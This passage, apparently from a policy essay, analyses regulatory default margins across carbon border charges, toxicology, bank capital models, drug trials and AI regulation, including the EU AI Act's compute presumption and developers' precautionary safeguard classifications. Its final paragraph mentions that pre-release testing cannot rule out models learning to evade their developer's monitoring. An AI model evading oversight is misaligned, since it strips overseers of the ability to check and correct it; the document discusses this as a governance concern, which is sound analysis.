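If verification costs €10 a tonne, the two cleanest plants verify in 2026, the third verifies in 2027, and the dirtiest never does. Even with the full mark-up, the dirtiest plant's customers pay for 2.6 tonnes when it emits 3.0. The mark-up narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the Commission based it on how much plants vary in general, and the plants that stay on the default are not a random selection.

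Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, propose making use of this problem by letting a firm pay either a tax on the emissions it discloses or a tax based on the average emissions of the firms that haven't disclosed. In the example, the default would start at 2.0 and the two cleanest plants would verify. The default would then rise to 2.55, the average of the other two, and the plant at 2.1 would verify as well. The last plant would face a default of 3.0, which is what it emits. Each clean plant that leaves raises the default for those that remain, so the regulator doesn't have to guess a mark-up.

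Cicala and colleagues estimate that such a scheme would bring significant gains for methane from oil and gas fields, and their earlier summary reported the same for imported steel. Both results are calculated rather than observed in a working scheme. In practice, clean plants might be slow to verify their emissions, and the default would have to change often enough for the process to work.

The EU's review of its defaults, due by December 2027, could wrongly lower them. The Commission plans to use data from its registry, which will hold real figures mainly for plants that gained by supplying them. If it averaged the figures for the three verified plants in the example, it would get 1.67, and with a 30% mark-up the default would fall from 2.6 to about 2.2. The dirtiest plant would then face a lower default because its rivals had reported their real emissions. To avoid this, the Commission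 needs an estimate of the whole industry's emissions, from which it can subtract those of the verified plants.

Some defaults already have more protection against plants using them to avoid reporting higher emissions. Eurometal's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* says that the Commission could use the 90th percentile of reported figures where it had more than 30 for a product from one country. It did so if the result was higher than the original default and the country supplied more than 3% of imports. Few plants would benefit from relying on a default near the top of the range, but it overcharges the many cleaner plants until they can get an audit.

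### What toxicology lacks

| | Sulphur readings | Pile tests | Import charge | Toxicology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of data | A valid hour | A tested pile | A verified plant figure | No common unit |
| Time until an error shows | Hours, once the monitor restarts | Days in a test, years in a building | A year or more, at an audit | Decades, if ever |
| How someone can check the data | Quality checks on the monitor | Repeat the load test | Visit the plant | Repeat the study |
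| Who prefers the default | A plant hiding a dirty stretch | A builder with a small job | Importers from dirty plants | The maker of an unusually toxic chemical |

Testing a sixth pile gives an engineer the same kind of information as testing the fifth, so a standard can specify how much each extra test reduces the margin. In toxicology, a cancer study in mice and a measurement of blood levels in volunteers provide different kinds of information, and a second cancer study may add very little to the first. A schedule that cut the margin by a fixed amount for each study would encourage companies to run whichever study was cheapest.

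Toxicologists also rarely find out whether a margin was right. When a sulphur monitor comes back on, its readings soon show whether the substitute figure was reasonable, and a company that loads another pile can see whether the first one was typical. But if a food additive harms one person in 10,000 after thirty years, probably nobody will connect the illness with the additive. Regulators therefore have little experience to draw on when deciding how much each extra study should reduce the margin.

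Adverse selection is also harder to correct for chemicals. If the Commission knows a country's total emissions, it can subtract those of the verified plants and work out what the others must emit on average. A chemicals regulator has no total toxicity from which to subtract that of the tested chemicals, so she may suspect that the untested ones are worse than average, but she can't calculate how much worse.

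A graded schedule could still work for parts of a toxicology assessment where collecting more data means repeating the same measurement. One such part is the comparison of blood levels in rats and volunteers, which cut a factor of 4 to 1 in the food-additive example. WHO lets the assessor use the average from about five volunteers, but a regulator could instead use the top of the confidence interval. If people's blood levels vary with a standard deviation of 40% of the average, and the error in the rat data is negligible, the factor would be about 1.4 with five volunteers and 1.15 with twenty. The additive's limit would then be 0.29 or 0.35 milligrams per kilogram a day, compared with 0.1 under the default and 0.4 if the regulator used the average.

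The company could tell before it started that five volunteers would be enough if the average came out as it hoped. Heavy consumers would take in 0.2 milligrams, so testing the other fifteen volunteers would not increase its sales.

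## Evidence produced by the party it benefits

The company in the last example needed five volunteers to get its additive on sale. It would normally choose the laboratory, approve the design, pay for the study and write the report, and it would gain if the volunteers' results were similar to the rats'. Regulators accept this arrangement because companies know their products and should bear the cost of defending them. The drawback is that the company producing the number wants it to be low.

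A company can invent data. In the 1970s, US investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory, had falsified toxicity studies. Regulators responded with "good laboratory practice", rules on record-keeping and inspection that make data harder to fabricate.

A company can report its results selectively. If a study measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The company can also choose a favourable method, such as testing on a strain of rat that resists the harm in question, or stop the study once the result is good enough. If there is no real difference, a researcher who checks the data after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, will still find one about 14% of the time.

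Of the ways to produce misleading evidence, only fabrication requires anyone to write down something false. An inspector who compares a study's report with the laboratory's records may therefore find nothing wrong, even if the study used unsuitable rats.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking rules contain a default much like the toxicologist's. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the standard approach in Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, a bank needed €8 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan to a company with no credit rating. A large bank could replace this figure with one based on its own model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year. If the estimate was 0.38%, the bank needed only about €5.20.

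*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used Germany's register of large loans to check banks' estimates of the chance of default. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen to use models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so between 2008 and 2012 these banks held some loans under their models and others still under the standard approach. The banks estimated the chance of default for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the models affected how much capital they needed.

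| Loans held by the 45 banks | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on the bank's model | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Capital based on the standard approach | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks' predictions were about a third too low where a low prediction saved them capital, and about a fifth too high where it didn't.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had loans of both kinds in the same year. Banks predicted a default rate 22 to 29% lower for the same firm when the prediction affected their capital requirement. The error was largest for the borrowers they rated safest, where a small reduction in the predicted rate lowered required capital most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks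 short of capital also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion.

They do not suggest that the banks committed outright fraud. Supervisors had examined each model, and a bank had to have used it for at least three years. The approved models were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. Banks also didn't lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. But banks underestimated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before.

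Loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions of a borrower that would have raised the estimate. Competition could also have produced some of the bias without any dishonesty, because the bank most optimistic about a firm is most likely to win its business. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew about the risk. That evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and could do so for only a small share of the loans. The same-borrower comparison is strong evidence that the incentive mattered, whatever the banks intended.

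### The output floor

In 2017 international regulators agreed on an "output floor" to limit how much a bank can save by using models. The bank adds up its loans and other assets, weighted by risk, once with its models (*M*) and once with the standard approach (*S*). Its capital then has to be at least

$$8\% \times \max(M,\ 0.725 \times S)$$

Suppose the standard total is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The standard approach would require €8 billion of capital, and the models alone would require €4.8 billion. With the floor, the bank needs €5.8 billion.

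Banks object that a floor weakens the reward for measuring risk well, and they have a point, at least for a bank already below the floor. If this bank collected better data and cut its modelled total from €60 billion to €50 billion, it would still need the same amount of capital. It could even replace safe loans with riskier ones until its modelled total reached the €72.5 billion floor without needing more capital, as long as the standard approach treated both kinds of loan alike.

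But the floor also removes the reward for understating risk below that level. A bank whose true total is €65 billion gains nothing by reporting €55 billion. Above the floor, a bank that reports €75 billion instead of a true €90 billion still saves €1.2 billion of capital. So a floor limits the damage from biased evidence without correcting the bias. For the safest quarter of the German loans, banks needed about €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, when actual default rates implied €6.10. A floor of 72.5% on those loans alone would have required €5.80, close to what the default rates implied. In practice the floor applies to the whole bank, so cautious estimates elsewhere can offset optimistic ones.

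The same agreement set a minimum for the predicted default rate itself. For loans to companies, the minimum is 0.05%, just below the 0.06% that the German banks predicted for their safest borrowers, so it would have done little to correct the largest errors.

Regulators were still arguing about the output floor in late 2026. The EU is phasing it in, and Walker's *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (2025) reported that the full version would raise EU banks' risk charges by 8% on average by 2033. In July 2026 the European Commission promised "clear proposals" to reform it. The EU's financial services commissioner thinks the floor is especially hard on Europe because many businesses there have no credit rating and rely on banks, according to The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*. The European Central Bank's supervisors support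 the floor. In October, Wilkes's *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (2026) reported that the French supervisor wants permanent changes, which supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist. Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) finds that making the EU's temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033. The Commission plans to publish draft laws in the first quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*.

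The US announced in March 2026 that it would not adopt the output floor, but the same proposals would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk at all. Orrick (2026) describes a single standardised calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Banks could still use models for market risk, where, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, the proposal rejects a floor. Comments closed in June, and Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) expected final rules later in the year. The US therefore proposes to make the default for credit risk compulsory for its largest banks, while the EU may let banks' evidence reduce it further.

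### When it pays to test a worthless product

A regulator can also set the standard of evidence so that bluffing loses money. Suppose a drug company knows that its drug does nothing. It can still pay for a trial and hope to pass by luck. If the trial costs *C*, approval is worth *R*, and a worthless drug passes with probability *α*, the company's average gain is

$$\alpha R - C$$

and it runs the trial whenever *α* is above *C*/*R*. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator can keep out all such companies by setting the false-pass rate at *C*/*R*. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the rate must be at most 5%.

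*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which worthless drugs pass trials too often. A trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and 5% of worthless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. A company therefore gains $40 million on average by testing a worthless drug. If companies test 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are worthless.

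They also apply the calculation to three simplified versions of how the FDA approves drugs, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The last three columns give a company's average gain from testing a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Worth $10bn | Worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | $13m |
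| One trial with a stricter test | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | $450m |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | $444m | $4.9bn |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one of its two trials succeeded and the other did not. Tetenov estimates the break-even rate for an average late-stage trial at about 15%. The usual standards are therefore stricter than needed to deter bluffing on an average drug, though they may be too loose for a very profitable one.

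The same calculation works for a default margin if the company has to prove that its chemical warrants a smaller one. In the earlier testing model, the study cost $3 million and a smaller margin saved the company $20 million, so the false-pass rate would have to be at most 15% to deter bluffing. If the regulator enlarged the default until the saving was $40 million, the limit would fall to 7.5%. A larger default margin therefore makes both honest testing and bluffing more attractive, so the regulator needs a test that bad evidence passes less often.

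The result shows only that a company won't run a trial if it *knows* its product is worthless. A company that thinks its drug has a 10% chance of working would still run the $50 million trial with a 5% false-pass rate, because it would have a 12.5% chance of winning $1 billion. Of the drugs that such companies got approved, 36% would be worthless. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) makes the related point that high profits encourage trials of drugs whose effectiveness is uncertain.

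The stated false-pass rate also has to be the actual one. If the company can check its data five times and stop when they look good, the rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and the company would make more than $90 million on average by testing a worthless drug. If it can pick the best of 20 outcomes, the rate rises to 64%. Running a second full trial and reporting only the better one would nearly double the chance of passing, to 9.75%, but it would also double the cost, and the company would lose $2.5 million on average. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally that a regulator should tighten the test for multiple attempts to the extent that extra attempts cost the company nothing.

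Bates and colleagues suggest a scheme that works even if a company collects its evidence in rounds and can stop after any of them. The regulator scores the evidence so that a worthless drug scores no more than 1 on average, and caps the company's earnings at the cost of its trial multiplied by its score. A company that knows its drug is worthless then cannot expect a profit. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results arrive. The FDA does not cap profits, so this would be a large change for drugs. A chemicals regulator could do something similar by limiting how much of a product the company may sell until the evidence improves.

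### Who paid for the chemical study

Some of the best-known evidence on sponsorship concerns bisphenol A, the plastics ingredient that California later listed. *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A shows the need for a new risk assessment* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted the published animal studies of low doses and found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Many of the studies that found no significant effects had used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates.

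Defenders of industry studies reply that sponsors often run better-controlled tests. Their studies tend to use more animals and follow standard protocols, and good laboratory practice lets inspectors check the raw data. University studies are often small, and university researchers have incentives too. Michaillat and McCloskey point out in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* that researchers have a reason to pursue statistically significant results because they bring greater rewards. Some of the 94 positive studies may therefore have found effects that weren't real.

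This reply is fair, but even a large, careful and well-documented study can miss an effect if it uses an insensitive strain of rat. Researchers can check for this by giving some of the animals an oestrogen known to cause the effect. If those animals don't respond, the study could not have detected an effect of bisphenol A either.

The count covers one disputed chemical and only 11 industry studies, and vom Saal was a leading researcher on the side that found effects. The count also can't separate the influence of money from other differences between the studies. The German bank data are more convincing because they compare estimates for the same borrower. An equivalent test in toxicology would have a company's laboratory and an independent one run the same protocol on the same chemical.

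A sponsor's interest does not make its evidence wrong. An industry-funded institute produced much of the tissue data that lowered the formaldehyde estimate, but U.S. Borax supplied measurements that slightly raised the factor for species differences.

### Safeguards

A regulator can require companies to register a study before it begins, stating what they will measure, how many subjects they will use and when they will stop. Since 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA in advance of studies they commission to support an application, and an application can fail if it leaves out a notified study without a good reason. This makes selective reporting and early stopping much easier to spot, but registration does less to prevent a biased method. German banks had to file a plan saying which portfolios would move to the new system and when, and they couldn't pick out individual loans. Their estimates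 were still too low. Registration would help more if the regulator also reviewed the design, including the choice of animal, before the study started.

A duty to report all results bars companies from withholding unfavorable studies, although in the testing model it also discouraged some companies from testing. The duty should also cover the data needed to check the results. Behn and colleagues could expose the banks' errors because the register held both the predictions and the actual defaults. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, which suggested that the banks thought some loans were riskier than they had reported.

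**Independent replication is the best protection against luck.** If a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.0625% chance of passing two. But a second laboratory that uses the same insensitive rats will repeat the error, so the regulator should choose the laboratory and approve the method, and the company should pay. The possibility of comparison may also help. Behn and colleagues found less underestimation for firms that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare that rating with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1% of the firms had one, so this is weak evidence. Replication takes money and animals, so it makes most sense when a single study would greatly reduce a margin.

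A floor protects people when the other safeguards fail, but the regulator has to set it with the company's incentive in mind. In the food-additive example, a good study cut the composite factor from 100 to 25. With a floor of 40, the limit would be 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, above the 0.2 that heavy consumers would take in, so the company would have a reason to test. With a floor of 60, the limit would be 0.17, and the company wouldn't test.

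The regulator can also give a reduced margin an expiry date, after which the default returns unless the company renews its case. The EU similarly limits its first approval of a new pesticide ingredient to at most ten years. Expiry works best when experience shows whether the original evidence was right, and even then errors can last. Banks had to validate their models every year, but the underestimation persisted throughout the five years of the German study. Supervisors checked models one at a time, and a single portfolio often contains too few defaults to reveal a problem. Among 200 loans, the banks' average prediction implies between three and four defaults a year and the actual rate about five, a difference that could easily be chance.

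With a food additive, there may be no record of harm to check. At renewal the regulator would again depend on the company's own studies, so that would be a good time to have an independent laboratory repeat the study that reduced the margin.

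## AI rules and commitments that presume risk until shown otherwise

The EU's AI Act uses a default to decide whether an AI model is powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale, which regulators find hard to measure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The model then counts as one with "systemic risk" unless the developer persuades the European Commission that it is an exception.

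A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just under the threshold. With 200 billion parameters it would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

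All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties that come with systemic-risk status, including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing the risks, and reporting incidents. The presumption determines only whether these extra duties apply. Evidence can lower a toxicologist's default factor of 100 to 66 or 25, but a developer whose evidence only partly rebuts the presumption gets no reduction in duties.

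### How a developer contests the presumption

*Article 52* (European Commission, official text as amended to July 2026) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers have to reserve computers in advance, the European Commission (2025) tells them in its guidelines on the Act to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, which means notice can be due before the model exists.

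The developer may send its counter-arguments with the notification. It can argue that the model's capabilities will not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. A developer can also argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but it can't rely on its safeguards to show this. That restriction seems right, because if good safeguards removed a model from the category, its developer would no longer have a duty under these rules to keep them working.

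The developer bears the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, the Commission asks whether the developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52 is worded more strictly, requiring the developer to demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge call the criteria qualitative and discretionary. The standard also changes over time, because "most advanced" is not a fixed level of capability. A model well short of the best one year might have matched them the year before.

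If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. The Commission must give reasons whichever way it decides, but Article 52 sets no deadline. The developer's duties continue until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to have been misleading.

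Article 52 also lets developers ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission itself designated their model as posing systemic risk and new reasons have arisen since the designation. The article provides no such procedure for developers whose models became subject to the duties through the presumption, even if much more capable models have since been released.

As of early October 2026, there is no public record of a developer succeeding. Some successes may not be visible, because the Commission has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has accepted. Companies have passed nearly the same test under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should be exempt from that law's strictest duties despite meeting its size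 thresholds. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried a similar argument and lost in court the following year. But user numbers and market position are easier to establish than what an unfinished AI model will be able to do.

#### Why few developers may bother

Suppose the extra duties would cost a developer €4 million over a model's life, and a case against the presumption costs €200,000 to prepare. If the Commission decided immediately, bringing the case would save the developer money on average whenever its chance of winning was above 5%. But much of the compliance work comes before the model goes on sale. If the developer has already spent three-quarters of the €4 million by the time the Commission decides, it can save only €1 million, and its chance of winning has to be above 20%.

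A developer that argues its case early can save more money, but it has to rely on forecasts. Measured results would be more convincing, but they are available only after much of the work is done, and the law doesn't clearly allow the developer to submit them later. A faster decision would help, as would a right to add test results when training ends.

The need for exceptions will grow as more models cross the threshold. Experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, using measures other than computing power, and creating a "rapid and reliable" way to contest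 the presumption. The text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* shows that the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. If the threshold stays the same, the default will become more cautious each year as it covers more models, even if no one decides that it should.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models trained with less computing power. The Commission can designate those models, but it must justify doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had lowered the priority of work on the designation criteria. This makes the presumption more important, since a developer below the threshold has little reason to volunteer worrying results.

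The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year. It can now demand information, test a model, order changes or a withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It still prefers to start with technical discussions. A developer that ignores the presumption today therefore takes a greater risk than one that did so in 2025.

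### The safety margin in the code of practice

Most of the companies concerned have signed the voluntary code, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. For each main risk, they define measurable capability tiers and say which safeguards each tier requires. They apply these criteria "incorporating a safety margin".

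The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty about

- the model, which may improve after the company has tested it;
- the tests, which may not have drawn out everything it can do;
- the safeguards, which somebody may get around.

The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on a test of planning cyberattacks, and adds a margin of 15 points, so that it acts at 45%. A model that scores 50% then needs stronger safeguards. If the company can show that better prompting and tools raised its earlier models' scores by no more than 5 points, it has a reason to cut the margin to 5 points and treat the same model as safe enough. The code supports this kind of argument by listing the past accuracy of similar assessments among the things to consider.

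But this is not a default margin in the toxicologist's sense, because the company could have chosen 5 points at the start and would then have had no reason to collect the evidence. In a report on each model, the company must explain its margin to the EU's AI Office and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Officials can use the report to object to a small margin, but they have no standard to compare it with.

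One clause of the code comes closer to the chemical defaults. Companies normally have to bring in independent evaluators. If a company searches early and can't find qualified ones, it may proceed, but it must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Missing evidence should therefore make the company more cautious, but the code doesn't specify by how much, so the effect could be large or negligible.

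#### Lighter duties for similar models

Under the code, a company can reduce the number of its duties by showing that a new model is a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with one already assessed, which the code calls the safe reference model. A chemical company does something similar when it registers a substance using data on a closely related one.

The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The company must also have enough information about that model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen with the new model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, both for general ability and for abilities relevant to the risk, and no other known difference may materially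 increase the risk. Slightly higher scores are allowed if they add no material risk. Where the company is unsure, it must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin", for which the code again gives no number.

The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model might qualify as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. For each risk where it qualifies, the company can skip independent evaluation before release and does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the company also does not have to update its report every six months. For similarly safe models, the code also waives the duty to publish a summary of the report.

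This sensibly spares a company from repeating work on a smaller, cheaper version of a model it already sells. The tests are clearer than those for contesting the presumption, and the company can run the benchmarks before it commits itself. However, the company makes the first judgement itself and justifies it to the AI Office in the model's report. An older reference model may never have gone through the full assessment, so a new model can count as "similarly safe" by comparison with one that nobody has examined closely.

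Small improvements could also add up. The code appears to let a similarly safe model serve as the reference for the next one, provided it has completed its own assessment. If each of ten releases scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original. The requirement that no step materially increase the risk should prevent this, but compliance is hard to judge when every step is small.

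If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out all the duties it skipped. A reduced requirement can therefore expire when the evidence behind it no longer holds, whereas most chemical factors have no such provision.

### Developers who assumed the worst about their own models

Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, apply similar defaults to themselves. Each has published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and each has sometimes added the safeguards before knowing whether a model had those capabilities.

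Anthropic presumed risk when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company couldn't show that a model was below that threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with tighter security against theft and filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. The chief executive and another senior officer made the final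 decision. Anthropic also used ASL-3 safeguards for later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability, which in biology means being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and treated it as High as a precaution. Evidence that the system gave novices too little help to meet that threshold would have justified a lower rating. An internal group advised on the rating, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI released the product with extra monitoring and took the same approach to GPT-5 the next month.

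In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for hacking. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this coding model was the first it launched that it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. A model meets that threshold if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. To lift the default, OpenAI would have had to satisfy itself that the model could not do this. It released the model with restrictions on risky uses and gave vetted security professionals fuller access.

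The next level, "Critical", is more demanding because it requires safeguards while a model is still in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Evidence that Astra fell short of Critical would have lifted the default, and OpenAI would again have judged that evidence itself. Instead, the company named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began a limited release and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

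The Astra case is the only one of the four in which the doubt ended in a finding, and the finding was unfavourable. A default margin normally gives a company no reason to report bad news. But OpenAI was already working under stricter controls when it made the finding, and it could still launch a restricted version, so the admission probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a chemical company with one product to sell.

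### Which of these work as penalty defaults

The table checks the AI cases against the four conditions for a penalty default, one in each column.

| Rule | Costs more than getting out? | Developer best placed to find out? | Usable way out? | Applies before the evidence arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | Perhaps, for a model well behind the leaders | Yes | Vague and untested | Yes, for new models |
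| Code's full duties, with relief for similar models | Probably, if benchmarks are cheap | Yes | Fairly clear | Yes |
| ASL-3 and "High" safeguards | Doubtful once the safeguards exist | Mostly | Yes, but the developer is the judge | Yes |
| "Critical" controls on Astra | Probably | Mostly | Yes, but the developer is the judge | Yes |

The EU presumption is the closest to a true penalty default, because a legislature set it and someone other than the developer decides on exceptions. Its main weakness is that developers who get an exception can gather less information, as can agencies that avoid an American environmental impact statement. That is acceptable here only if the model really is ordinary.

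The code's relief for similar models is well designed as an incentive because developers can predict fairly well what evidence will earn it. But it mainly encourages them to submit easy-to-produce benchmark results and excuses them from more thorough tests. It helps a regulator save effort on familiar models but would do little to help one learn about new models.

The ASL-3 and High classifications protect people while the risk is unknown, which is one aim of a default margin. They do much less to encourage testing. A developer that has built filters for one model can use them on the next at modest extra cost, whereas measuring how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes months and could cost more than leaving the filters on. The American states that cleaned up their rivers before finishing the analysis were in a similar position. The public may be safer, but nobody finds out whether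 the original worry was justified.

The controls on Astra put more pressure on OpenAI because they interrupted its own work. OpenAI could remove them by showing that Astra was below Critical, and every week of restricted work until then was expensive. But this also gave OpenAI a reason to set itself an easy test, and its own rules prevented it from doing so.

### When the developer can rewrite the rule

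Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. This was the harshest default in its policy. The pause would have lasted until the company showed that it could continue safely, and it could have cost far more than any filter.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published plans for improving safety and regular reports about risk.

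If a three-month pause would cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales, and changing its policy would cost $300 million in lost trust, the developer does better to change the policy. But it would keep a promise to install a $50 million filter, because breaking that promise would cost more. Self-imposed defaults are therefore likely to hold for inexpensive safeguards and give way when they become expensive, which is also when a pause would be most likely to matter. The record is consistent with this, though it is short. All four precautionary classifications still allowed a launch, and Anthropic removed the commitment that might have prevented one.

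Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer may not make anyone safer. If only the careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one would lose its influence over it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a High-capability system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the rival.

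This is a strong argument against expecting one company to keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage, but a much weaker one against the default itself, since a law that applied to every developer would remove most of that disadvantage. Food companies accept the factor of 100 partly because their competitors face it too. Companies outside the law's reach would still be a problem.

The developers also say that the science is too young for fixed rules. A company that wrote down its thresholds in 2023 was guessing which abilities would matter and how to measure them. Anthropic later could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the company's own threshold. McClellan and North made a similar case for flexibility in the chemical dispute of 1994. The argument justifies changing a threshold when better evidence appears, but only Anthropic's first argument could justify accepting a different level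 of risk because a competitor exists.

The EU code limits this freedom somewhat. A company that signs it must keep its safety policy up to date, record how and why it made each change, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. A company can still rewrite its own default, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order further safeguards if it finds the new version too weak.

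## Whether AI developers should face margins only evidence can reduce

The EU's code of practice lets each developer choose its own safety margin. A legislature could instead set one default margin for all large developers and let a developer reduce it only with evidence that an outside body accepts.

### Who should have to prove what

The main argument for such a rule is that developers know more about their models than anyone else. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that some of this knowledge is tacit and hard to pass on even when the law requires sharing, so it is more efficient to make developers work out which safety practices are adequate. Developers can also test more cheaply, because they already have the model and its training records, while outsiders have to get access to both. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, depended on OpenAI for special access to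 GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning. METR said that even with that access, a test before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring.

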